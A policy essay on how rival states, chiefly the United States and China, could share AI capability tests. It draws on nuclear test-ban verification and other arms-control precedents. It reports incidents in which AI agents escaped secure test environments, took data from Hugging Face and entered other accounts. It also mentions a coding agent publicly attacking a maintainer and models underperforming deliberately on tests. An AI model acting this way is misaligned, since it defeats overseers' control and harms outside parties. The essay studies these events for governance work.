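In a post published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the Canadian AI Safety Institute says testers should be open by default. They should publish their aim, their method, the model version and settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest. They should withhold hazardous questions and answers, techniques that would help people misuse a model, and questions that developers might train on. Instead of releasing a hazardous dataset, they can explain how they built and checked it, perhaps with a few invented examples.

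The institute would give different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the model's developer. A rival state doesn't fit any of these groups because it needs far more evidence than the public does, but a government won't trust it with the material it shares with allies. Secure hardware suits this case because it lets a rival check a result without seeing the test questions.

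The harder objection is scientific. The institute wants other testers to be able to repeat an evaluation "where feasible", but they need the questions it would withhold. Outsiders can rerun the disputed test of DeepSeek R1-0528 because all the materials are public. By reading the full records, testers in the International Network found a wrongly named file in one puzzle, a mistake that could distort scores for years if the test were secret.

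Other scientists can do some of this work without seeing the questions. They can have an enclave rerun the test to see whether the score is stable. They can also write new questions from the published description and see whether models rank in the same order, which is a stronger check because it would expose a badly designed test. But neither method shows which question was faulty, so somebody outside the tester's government has to read at least a sample. For cyber tasks, the tester can publish everything once users have installed the fixes. Some biological questions will never be safe to publish, so results based on them will always deserve less confidence than results anybody can check.

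Withholding a few questions isn't enough to prevent contamination, either. The institute warns that developers can use published questions to generate similar training material, so testers may have to withhold a large share of the test. The institute doesn't specify how large that share should be.

### Why open weights remove half the problem

The developer of an open-weight model has no weights to hide. The tester can download the model and run it on its own computers without revealing the questions, which Trask and colleagues call "trivial". It can also remove the safeguards without asking anyone, and publish the fingerprint of the file it tested so that anyone who has downloaded the model can check that their copy is the same.

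The tester still has to prove its score to others. If CAISI reported that a Chinese open-weight model had failed a secret test, Beijing could suspect CAISI of inventing the result. An enclave would help, and the choice of chip is easier in this case. CAISI could run the test on a Chinese-made chip, if a suitable one existed, in an American building with no network connection. Beijing would then have a certificate from hardware it trusts, and even if the chip had a backdoor, it would be hard to use it to send the questions to China. Beijing would still have to worry that the Americans had tampered with the chip.

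This advantage begins only when the developer publishes the weights. A test meant to prevent a dangerous release has to happen before then, when an open-weight model needs the same protection as a closed one.

It also does little for Chinese testers, who still need an American company's consent to test its closed models properly. Even allies can't count on that consent. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Secure hardware would remove the risk to the weights as a reason to refuse, but a company could still object to the delay or the possible result.

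## What do earlier arms agreements show about setting measurable limits?

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons of TNT. They took another 16 years to bring into force a method of checking each other's tests. Their Threshold Test Ban Treaty is probably the best precedent for an AI capability threshold, because both sides needed a numerical limit, a way to measure yields and an allowance for error. Other arms agreements rely on rougher numbers or on definitions in words, and they have failed in different ways.

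### A treaty with a blank space

Negotiators in Moscow wrote the treaty in about three weeks. Timerbaev (2007), who represented the Soviet foreign ministry, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that they had the text printed on special treaty paper with a gap for the limit. President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, filled in the gap at their summit and signed the treaty on 3 July 1974.

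Accounts of how they arrived at 150 differ. Timerbaev repeats a former White House official's remark, made at a reception ten years later, that the US military wanted 600 kilotons, Henry Kissinger brought the figure down to 200, and Nixon then proposed 150. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the figure went up. The US arms control agency recommended 75, Nixon proposed 100, and Kissinger raised it overnight because the defense secretary insisted on at least 150. The second version fits better with *National Security Decision Memorandum 256* (Kissinger, 1974), which told officials before the summit that the limit must be at least 100. Nobody in either version calculated what size of explosion would make the world more dangerous.

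Both governments could accept a limit of 150 kilotons because it barely restricted them. Timerbaev says they had essentially finished developing their largest warheads. The limit didn't take effect until 1976, and Kissinger's memorandum ordered a programme to complete all essential tests above 100 kilotons before then. According to van der Vink and Paine, some of the weapons the United States tested in the meantime had yields two to seven times the limit. If states announced a red line for AI that took effect two years later, companies would have the same reason to hurry.

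White House and State Department advisers Lodal and Sonnenfeldt foresaw that a high limit would achieve little. In March 1974, in *Threshold Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip*, they told Kissinger that a threshold ban would be "essentially a cosmetic agreement with little real significance". They were mostly right about its effect on weapons. Fourteen years later, *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found that test limits had not reduced the number of tests or stopped either side from developing new warheads. The report is also the best account of the measurement dispute.

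### One reading, two explosions

American officials first considered limiting a test's seismic magnitude, a measure of how strongly it shakes the ground. Lodal and Sonnefeldt discussed a limit of 5.75. The Department of Defense and Atomic Energy Commission's *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974) suggested 5.8 and would have allowed a few larger tests each year for a limited period. A magnitude limit is attractive because each side could read the result from its own instruments.

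But explosions of very different sizes can produce the same seismic reading. Lodal and Sonnefeldt estimated that a magnitude of 4.5 could mean 5 kilotons in hard rock or 50 in soft rock. A state could also muffle a test by setting it off in an underground cavity. The two governments therefore limited the yield itself, and each had to estimate the other's yields from seismic readings.

The formulas American officials used for this were secret, but the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives later ones for the two main test sites, with yields in kilotons:

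Nevada: magnitude = 3.87 + 0.86 × log(yield)

East Kazakhstan: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.77 × log(yield)

Suppose a Soviet test produces a reading of 6.1. An analyst who uses the Nevada formula subtracts 3.87 and divides by 0.86, which gives 2.59. The estimated yield is 10 to that power, about 390 kilotons, which looks like a flagrant violation. With the formula for East Kazakhstan, the same reading gives about 140 kilotons, which is legal. The formulas are meant for yields below 150 kilotons, so 390 is only a rough extrapolation.

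| Seismic reading | Yield by the Nevada formula | Yield by the East Kazakhstan formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5.75 | About 150 kilotons | About 50 kilotons |
| 5.8 | About 175 kilotons | About 57 kilotons |
| 6.1 | About 390 kilotons | About 140 kilotons |

The first row shows how a limit on seismic magnitude could have gone wrong. Lodal and Sonnefeldt thought that a magnitude of 5.75 corresponded to about 140 kilotons in hard rock like that at the Soviet site. Under the later formulas, a limit of 5.75 would have held the Soviet Union to about 50 kilotons while allowing the United States 150, and the Soviet Union would have had good reason to complain. The comparison is approximate because seismic networks calculate magnitude in slightly different ways.

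The difference arises because the rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the seismic energy, while the colder rock beneath East Kazakhstan transmits it well. Americans had known for years that this could mislead them. In 1965 they set off an 80-kiloton explosion called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

A benchmark score measures a model's capability indirectly, as a seismic reading measures a bomb's yield. Two states that both draw a line at 40% have the same limit only if the test works the same way for both countries' models. If Chinese testers reach an American model through a paid service that refuses some of their requests, their scores will understate what the model can do, much as Nevada's hot rock weakened the seismic signals from nuclear tests.

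### The argument over Soviet cheating

The Reagan administration told Congress in 1987 that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. By then, American analysts had been correcting for the difference in rock for years and had increased the correction several times as the evidence improved, but they still disagreed about its size. Under the Nevada formula, a correction that is too small by 0.1 magnitude units makes a 150-kiloton test look like one of almost 200 kilotons.

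The Office of Technology Assessment found that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit. Random error would produce this result if both sides were testing close to the limit. The office calculated that if a state carried out 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons, there was a 92% chance that at least one would appear to be 225 kilotons or more. It concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with compliance.

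Supporters of the accusation also noted that the largest explosions in Kazakhstan grew about two years after the treaty. But the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests there from the Arctic. It had also offered to let Americans measure explosions at the site. A government hiding violations would have been unlikely to make that offer, because better calibration would have exposed past violations as well as future ones.

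The Defense Department made the uncertainty in seismic estimates sound worse than it was. It told senators that the estimates had a "factor of two" uncertainty, so a test measured at 150 kilotons could really have been 300. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or less. The chance that two such tests would both measure that low was about one in 1,600, and for three it was one in 64,000. A state that wants to cheat can't rely on random error, because the next reading could just as easily be too high.

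These odds don't apply to systematic error, which pushes every reading in the same direction. If the United States had consistently underestimated Soviet yields and the Soviet Union had known it, repeated tests would have been as misleading as a single one. Similarly, repeating an AI cyber test will probably expose a model that passed by luck, but if testers always stop the model after 30 messages, a hundred repetitions won't reveal what it could do with 300.

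Analysts could reduce random error by combining measurements from different kinds of seismic wave. At the Nevada site, three methods had uncertainty factors of 1.45, 1.74 and 2.13, and a weighted average of the three had a factor of 1.33. Combining several dangerous-capability tests could also reduce random error if their errors were independent, but a model that deliberately underperformed would probably do so on all of them.

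Because weapon designers can't predict a yield exactly, negotiators for the two governments also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would lead to consultations without counting as a violation. According to the State Department's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding*, the United States then decided to test weapons designed for the full 150 kilotons. That left no margin for a weapon that turned out slightly stronger than planned.

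In practice, it became reasonable to accuse the other side only when the estimate was some way above the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment put that point at about 180 to 190 kilotons and compared the leeway to a police officer not fining a driver who is slightly over the speed limit. An AI agreement should state in advance both the limit and the score that would justify an accusation. Otherwise, one government may dismiss a score just above the limit as measurement error while the other calls it a breach.

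American standards for accuracy also changed. In 1974 officials accepted measurements within a factor of two, but by the late 1980s they wanted a factor of 1.3, the accuracy claimed for the instrument the administration favoured. The Office of Technology Assessment objected that the required accuracy should depend on how dangerous cheating would be. A government that wanted to avoid an AI agreement could likewise demand better evidence each time the tests improved.

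### Measuring each other's bombs

The original protocol included a remedy for the dispute. Each side was to describe the geology of its test sites and disclose the yields of two explosions in each geologically distinct area, so that the other could calibrate its readings. But they would exchange this data only when they ratified the treaty. Senators hesitated to ratify partly because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately, and without ratification they couldn't get the data that would have improved the measurements. The two sides didn't exchange the data until June 1988. An AI agreement should require calibration before its limit becomes binding.

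The disclosed yields also needed an independent check, since a state could lie about them. In 1987 specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to work on this problem, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. They planned one explosion at each country's test site, with both sides measuring the yield. A presidential statement held by the Reagan Library (1988) announced the first, in Nevada, on 17 August 1988. The second followed near Semipalatinsk in East Kazakhstan that September.

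The main American instrument, CORRTEX, was an electrical cable in a hole roughly ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and equipment on the surface recorded how quickly the cable shortened. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave, so scientists could work out the yield from this rate. The method didn't depend on the rock deep beneath the site, but scientists still had to know the properties of the rock around the bomb.

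CORRTEX required foreign staff and equipment at the test site for every explosion it measured. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that a few such measurements would be enough to calibrate the site, and that distant seismic stations could then be just as accurate. The new protocol kept both methods, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

States could try something similar with AI. Each would give the other's testers full access to one older closed model at a neutral site. The testers would also run the model through its ordinary paid service and compare the two scores. The difference would show how much limited access lowers a result, and the testers could use it to adjust their scores for newer models. Unlike the rock under Kazakhstan, companies' safeguards change from one model to the next, so the adjustment would be rough.

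The Senate approved ratification unanimously in September 1990, and the treaty came into force on 11 December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier. Van der Vink and Paine mostly blame politics for the delay, arguing that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the technical uncertainty to avoid further limits. They had a stake in the argument, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own monitoring project with Soviet scientists, and van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study. His role in both also means that the two main critical accounts aren't independent. But the Reagan administration openly opposed further limits on testing, which supports their explanation.

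The limit seems to have held without a working verification system. Both governments announced in 1976 that they would observe it, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), and together they carried out about 500 tests over the next 14 years. This is encouraging for an AI agreement that begins as an unverified promise, though this one was easy to keep because neither side badly needed larger tests.

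### The same device for peace and war

The Soviet Union also used nuclear explosions for civilian work such as creating underground gas stores, and wanted to continue. The State Department's *PNE Treaty* (1976) points out that there is "no essential distinction" between the technology of peaceful nuclear explosives and that of weapons. The two governments therefore agreed on a companion treaty that set the same limit of 150 kilotons for any single peaceful explosion, so neither could get round the weapons limit by calling a weapons test peaceful.

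The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty took 18 months to negotiate because peaceful explosions happened away from the test sites, in places whose geology the other side didn't know. For groups of explosions with a combined yield above 150 kilotons, the other side could send observers. They could check the yield of each explosion, but the protocol barred them from the device and from any information about its design. Testers who measure a model's ability without seeing its weights would work under a similar rule.

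The common limit is a useful precedent for cyber, where defenders and attackers need the same skills. A threshold can apply to what a model does, whatever its developer says it is for. But a cyber limit would mean giving up more, because the United States had lost interest in peaceful nuclear explosions by 1976, whereas companies in both countries rely on AI models to find and repair software flaws.

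### Monitoring before a treaty

Scientists can do much of the technical work before governments agree on a limit. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design an international system for exchanging seismic data, although there was no complete test ban for the system to monitor. The group had members from both sides of the Cold War. It ran its first large trial in 1984, exchanging basic measurements from stations around the world. A second trial in 1991 used fuller recordings, and a third began in 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

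When negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, they could base its monitoring system on equipment and procedures that scientists had already tested. The scientists had also spent two decades learning which data one another's stations could reliably provide. This technical readiness has not produced the political agreement needed to bring the treaty into force, but the monitoring system operates anyway and has detected North Korea's nuclear tests.

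The group's task was deliberately narrow. It studied how to collect and exchange data and left governments to decide whether the system was good enough to police a ban. The International Network's guidance on AI evaluations is limited in a similar way. The important difference is that the seismologists included Soviet scientists from the beginning, while the Network has no Chinese member. The proposed rerun of DeepSeek R1-0528 on Cybench would be a reasonable first trial for a group that included both the United States and China.

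### Plutonium by weight, missiles by range

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections using a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material with which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. The agency sets it at 8 kilograms for plutonium and at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Inspectors use the figure as a goal for how large a diversion they should be able to detect. It is not a limit on states, which can legally hold far more material under inspection.

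Critics have long argued that the significant quantity for plutonium, 8 kilograms, is too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms, and a skilled weapons team could make a smaller explosion with less. But lowering the number would make inspections harder and more expensive, and measurement error at large plants can already exceed the current figure. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the error could be as much as 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and frequent checks. AI testers face the same temptation to choose a threshold because they can measure it, and they should say so if a lower threshold would match the danger better.

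Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an export-control arrangement that began in 1987, apply their strictest controls to missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The 500-kilogram threshold was based on the weight of a relatively crude nuclear warhead, and the 300-kilometre threshold on the size of a region where a state might use one.

A missile flies further with a lighter load, so an exporter could stay under one of the rule's two limits by choosing which combination of range and payload to advertise. The members therefore consider every combination the missile could achieve, which is equivalent to good elicitation in AI testing.

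Even so, a precise limit encourages people to build just below it. Russia, a member, and India, which had not yet joined, gave their BrahMos missile an official range of 290 kilometres. After India joined in 2016, the two countries extended the range. An AI developer could also train a model to score just below a published limit, particularly if the developer had copies of the test.

The numerical limits also became outdated. Chemical and biological weapons can be much lighter than 500 kilograms, so in the early 1990s the members extended their controls to missiles that could deliver them. The rule later applied to large, slow drones that resembled aircraft more than missiles. In 2020 the United States loosened its own policy on these drones after complaints that China, which isn't a member, was winning the sales. When a major supplier isn't bound by a common limit, the other suppliers come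 under pressure to relax it.

### When the limit is a definition

In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls, tried to define dangerous software in words. Its members wanted to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. They defined "intrusion software" roughly as software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections, and either takes data or makes the device run instructions from outside. The controls applied to products that create, deliver or communicate with such software, and to technology for developing it.

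Security researchers objected that this also described their work. They write exploits to prove that a flaw is real, then send them to colleagues and software companies in other countries. Under a strict reading, a researcher might have needed an export licence to warn a foreign company about a flaw in its product. When the US government proposed rules to apply the controls in 2015, it received so much criticism that it went back to renegotiate the wording. In 2017 the members added exemptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents, and narrowed the part about communication so that it covered only command-and-control software.

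The drafters had described a technique that both attackers and defenders use. A red line for "any model that can write a working exploit" would have the same flaw. It would be safer to test a definition on real cases first, including a security firm, a university laboratory and a criminal gang, to see which it covers.

The Biological Weapons Convention defines its ban by purpose. States may not develop or hold biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. This wording has lasted since 1972 because it doesn't depend on a list of organisms or techniques. A government can't evade the ban by inventing a new pathogen, and a hospital can still keep samples for making vaccines.

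The Biological Weapons Convention's ban depends on purpose, which inspectors can't measure. The convention has no verification system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining. Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would fail to catch cheats and would expose defence and commercial secrets. A capability test can't fill this gap, because it measures what a model can help someone do rather than what that person intends. It could still support a narrower promise to keep such help away from novices.

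### What is different about AI

A kiloton meant the same thing in 1990 as in 1974, but an AI model's abilities depend on the tools and computing budget it is given, and both keep improving after training ends. A test result therefore needs an expiry date, and states should repeat the test when a much better scaffold appears. For open-weight models, the first test also needs a safety margin, because the developer can't recall the weights if a later test finds a dangerous ability.

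Seismologists could check their estimates against CORRTEX because the two methods measure an explosion's yield independently. Nobody has a comparable independent way to measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A more thorough test can show that an earlier one underestimated that ability, but it can't rule out that the model is capable of more.

Dangerous AI capabilities are also harder to detect than nuclear tests. Seismic stations around the world could pick up any explosion near 150 kilotons without the cooperation of the country responsible, though the Soviet Union could still dispute the size of a test. A company can train a model in a data centre without producing any signal that identifies what the model can do, and a state could deny that a secret model exists.

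AI testers have one advantage over the seismologists, who could observe each nuclear explosion only once. Testers can run the same model hundreds of times, change one setting at a time and read the full record. This lets them reduce random error easily, so they can spend most of their effort on finding systematic errors.

They also have much less time. The Office of Technology Assessment recommended starting with a limit that existing instruments could monitor well, then lowering it as the monitoring network improved. That approach suits instruments that improve over time. Cyber ranges lose their usefulness as models improve, as "The Last Ones" did within months. An agreement that wrote one range permanently into its main text could be useless before it came into force. The nuclear negotiators put their measurement rules in a separate protocol, so in 1990 they could replace them all without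 renegotiating the 150-kiloton limit.

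## Who could run shared tests, and what should follow when a limit is crossed?

No existing organisation could run a shared test for the United States and China today. Those that test models well either belong to one side or need companies' permission, and none of the organisations that include both countries test models. A small technical group set up by the two governments looks like the best place to start, though others would have to do any work that it couldn't do credibly.

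### Seven candidates

| Candidate | Status in December 2026 | Access to models | Technical skill | Acceptable to both capitals | Able to keep secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Network | Ten members, without China | Good in the US and UK, but voluntary | High | Not to Beijing | Yes, among allies |
| US–China technical group | Doesn't exist, though the two governments have agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel | Each state could open its own companies' models | High, if the countries' main testers join | Yes, by design | Each side could keep its own tasks |
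| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts, appointed in February 2026 | None | High, but it reviews research | Washington opposed the appointments | Poor |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Founded in July 2026 with 29 members | None known | Unproven | Not to Washington | Unproven |
| Standards bodies such as ISO | Active, with American and Chinese members | None | Good on methods | Yes | Poor, because they publish their work |
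| Agency like the IAEA | Proposal only | Would depend on a treaty | It would have to hire testers | Only after a treaty | Possible, with strict rules |
| Independent institutes | Several already test models | By invitation | High | Depends on the institute | Good in small trials |

Some researchers expected the International Network to grow into a global agency. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketched five steps. Governments would run their first evaluations, build up the Network, agree on safeguards at summits, monitor compliance and finally try out inspections of data centres. States would join because only those with a certified system of regulation could import advanced chips. Belfield thought the process might take years or decades. The incentive now looks like the weakest part of the plan, because the United States already restricts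 China's access to those chips. China could easily see certification as an extension of those export controls that would also require it to accept inspections.

China has meanwhile founded its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement creating it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement's aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan are among the members, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as a push to shape AI governance outside the UN system. Neither account mentions any power to test models. If WAICO starts testing, it and the Network could at least test the same open-weight models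 and compare results.

The UN panel and the standards bodies are suited to work that involves no secrets. The panel's members serve as individual experts and write reports on civilian AI, so it could tell other countries each year what the two powers' tests had found. ISO could turn an agreed method for counting refusals or calculating error bars into a standard. But ISO usually takes about three years to write a standard, and "The Last Ones" went from unsolved to routinely solved within months.

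Independent institutes need funding and permission to run tests, and relying on others for these can weaken their independence. After the July incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to assess how its models had behaved. Both organisations promised to publish the terms of their engagement, which helps, but OpenAI had still chosen its own assessors.

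The American government's own tests have a similar problem. Trump's June order on early access to models also set up a classified cyber benchmark. The National Security Agency (NSA) helps to write it, and the NSA director alone decides which models meet it. A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) argues that nobody outside the agency would catch its errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres run the tests and report that a model "exceeds threshold", "does not exceed threshold" or is "undetermined", though the NSA director would still decide. The memo estimates that this would cost $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that.

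Rival states should copy that separation of roles. Scientists from both countries could write the tasks, a different team could run them, and the two governments could decide how to respond. They should also copy the "undetermined" verdict, because many tests will be inconclusive even when run honestly. The classified benchmark itself can't serve as a shared limit, because China can't see where the line is.

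In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, suggest who might staff a joint channel for reporting incidents. They would pair the State Department and CAISI with China's foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator that assesses models before release. The same agencies could run a testing group, with the Shanghai AI Laboratory added for its experience. EconoTimes notes that neither government has yet said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

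### Agree on words first

Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, another IAPS proposal, recommends a standing dialogue to agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set up procedures for notifying the other side, and review incidents afterwards. It would be modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 to discuss safety at sea. Technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists would work in subgroups.

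A sceptic can point to the record of existing hotlines. Elmgren and Koh recall that China did not answer calls from Washington after the bombing of its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or a collision between military aircraft in 2001. Calls on the defence ministries' telephone link need 48 hours' notice, and China did not use the link during the crises over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon of 2023. Beijing might also demand concessions for taking part.

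Elmgren and Koh reply that neither side has much reason to bargain over a channel if both feel equally threatened. They cite Xi's repeated calls for warning systems and the concern about Claude Mythos in both capitals. They would put the channel in civilian agencies and use it regularly, so that the people at each end know each other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise want the two governments to develop "a habit of talking".

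That answers the worry about concessions better than the worry about silence, because a government that wants to show anger can stop answering a civilian phone too. But the dialogue takes few resources, and its definitions would remain useful even if the calls stopped. Its main limitation is that it restrains nobody, since two governments could agree on exactly what counts as a dangerous cyber capability and go on building it.

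### A treaty that can stop a model

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a stronger treaty. Training above a set amount of compute would trigger audits of the model, the developer's security and its management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. The treaty is "conditional" because developers could continue unless the auditors objected.

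The auditors would have to make a high-stakes decision with tests that can't support it. Scholefield and colleagues themselves report that researchers consider evaluation an immature science, and that UK AISI has said its tests can't certify a system as safe. They also cite researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that does badly on a dangerous-capability test is probably safe, while one that does well isn't necessarily dangerous. He would work backwards from evidence that would persuade a sceptical official, such as a controlled trial of whether novices could make a biological weapon.

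The paper proposes several kinds of audit and a structure that can change as the science improves. The power to pause would still have to come from national law, because CAISI can't stop an American company today and a network of institutes can't use a power its members lack.

### Limiting compute instead

Scher and colleagues would avoid capability tests almost entirely. Their draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They argue that nobody knows how much training produces a particular dangerous ability, and that setting the limit too high could be catastrophic, so states should set it low. The ban would rule out new training runs on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

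Compute thresholds are easier to check than capability thresholds, but no less arbitrary. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their main regulatory threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

A fixed compute limit also weakens as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the slowest rate Barnett cites, a legal training run could match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months. At his fastest rate, sixtyfold a year, it would take four months. For this reason, Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research into better algorithms, which inspectors would enforce through interviews and whistleblowers. Policing research is far harder than counting chips, because researchers can remember a good idea without writing it down.

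A more immediate objection for cyber is that the agreement is meant to preserve the use of existing AI, and existing models can already take over simulated company networks. A freeze would stop them from becoming much more dangerous, but somebody would still have to test them and decide who may use them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks, including lost benefits, giving up the American lead and some added risk of authoritarian control. They think the risk of human extinction outweighs all of these. A government that shares their fear may accept the drawbacks, but one that mainly fears cybercriminals almost certainly won't. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will doesn't exist yet.

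The best argument for a compute limit is still that it can apply before a model exists. States could use a compute threshold to decide when testing must begin, then repeat the capability tests during training.

### From a notice to a halt

A capability threshold is incomplete unless it specifies what should happen when a model crosses it. Koessler and colleagues even include the matching safeguards in their definition of a threshold. Companies have already tried most of the possible responses on their own.

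| Finding | Response | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Model crosses a warning line | Tell the other government and repeat the test with a larger budget | None between rival states |
| Result is undetermined, or close to the red line | Add safeguards and protect the weights better | OpenAI's new controls before its verdict on Astra |
| Model crosses a red line for public release | Allow vetted users only, and don't publish the weights | Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview |
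| Safeguards fail, or the developer loses control | Stop the test or training run until the developer has fixed the problem | OpenAI's pause in September 2026 |

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports in Fortune that OpenAI paused training after its agents again got out of a secure test environment, because the improvements it made after the July attack weren't enough. The pause shows that a leading company can stop training without a treaty. But OpenAI decided when to stop and could decide when to start again. If rival states agreed to pause, each would want to see that the other's chips were idle, and both would need to agree on a condition for restarting.

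The warning line has to sit far enough below the red line to leave time for a response. Suppose the length of cyber task that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, as UK AISI estimated. The red line is a task that takes an expert ten hours, governments test every three months, and companies need six months to build safeguards. A model might cross the warning line the day after a test, so the governments need nine months' notice in all. Over nine months, task length grows by:

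2^(9/4.7) ≈ 3.8

The warning line should therefore be set at 10/3.8, or about 2.6 hours, and it would need to be lower if progress speeds up.

A line that low will produce many false alarms. These are acceptable when the response is a phone call and a second test, but they would be ruinous if the response were a halt, so a line can be set lower when crossing it triggers a less disruptive response.

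Governments could also draft emergency measures before they need them. Chatham House, the British think tank, recommends ready-made tools for particular kinds of crisis, so that a response needn't wait for a comprehensive treaty. For example, the United States and China might prepare a one-page agreement to jointly suspend a particular kind of test for two weeks, and sign it only if something goes wrong.

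### When an incident should trigger a response

Incidents, as well as tests, can show that a model is dangerous. According to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), incidents supply the evidence governments need to refine and enforce red lines. Somebody then has to decide which incidents deserve another government's attention.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an incident should lead to international coordination (escalation), an alert that shares information, or no international response. They tried the criteria on ten cases.

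| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Cyber-espionage by a China-linked group using Claude Code; mass production of sexual deepfakes with Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; two Russian influence campaigns |
| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; military AI targeting; a company's alleged failure to report a violent user |

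The criteria worked better for sudden, severe events with a clear cause than for harm that builds up slowly. Neither the deepfakes nor the chatbot cases reached the "severe" level in any single category of harm. Both met the criteria only because the researchers treated many small harms as one. That seems right for the deepfakes, which Grok produced at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour, but another team could have reached a different verdict. The same researchers both wrote and applied the criteria, so nobody knows yet whether American and Chinese officials would agree on the results.

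The study is more convincing about what existing laws miss. The EU's AI Act and California's law mostly require companies to report only after harm is confirmed, but a developer may see the theft of a model's weights and never see the attack that follows. Gomez and colleagues therefore want immediate escalation when a model has helped with a weapon of mass destruction, when somebody has stolen its weights, or when the developer has lost control of it. They borrow the idea from the World Health Organization, whose members must report even a single case of smallpox at once.

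Two of the results would cause trouble between Washington and Beijing. The researchers discarded the military case because they follow existing legal exemptions, so their criteria don't help with weapons integration. The espionage case was one of their clearest escalations, but Elmgren and Koh would keep such a case out of a US–China channel because they want to exclude hostile acts attributed to a state. There probably couldn't be a channel without that exclusion, but it means the channel wouldn't cover some of the most serious incidents.

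### The Hugging Face incident

The attack of July 2026 can serve as a test case for the criteria. OpenAI (2026) confirmed the main facts in a statement on 21 July and added to it a week later. OpenAI was internally testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, both with reduced refusals, could build exploits when the models broke out of the test environment and took the answers from Hugging Face's production database. They also got into four accounts on other services. OpenAI says it never intended to release the prototype, which early news reports called an unreleased successor to Sol.

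| Criterion | The July incident |
|---|---|
| AI was a cause | Yes |
| The case falls in an excluded field, such as military use | No |
| Immediate trigger, such as loss of developer control | Yes, so **escalate** |
| It shares a root cause with earlier incidents | Probably |
| Harm was severe or catastrophic | No, on the public evidence |
| Containing it needed international help | Apparently not |
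| It did irreversible damage across borders | None reported |
| It was a near miss that exposed a wider weakness | Yes, enough for an **alert** |

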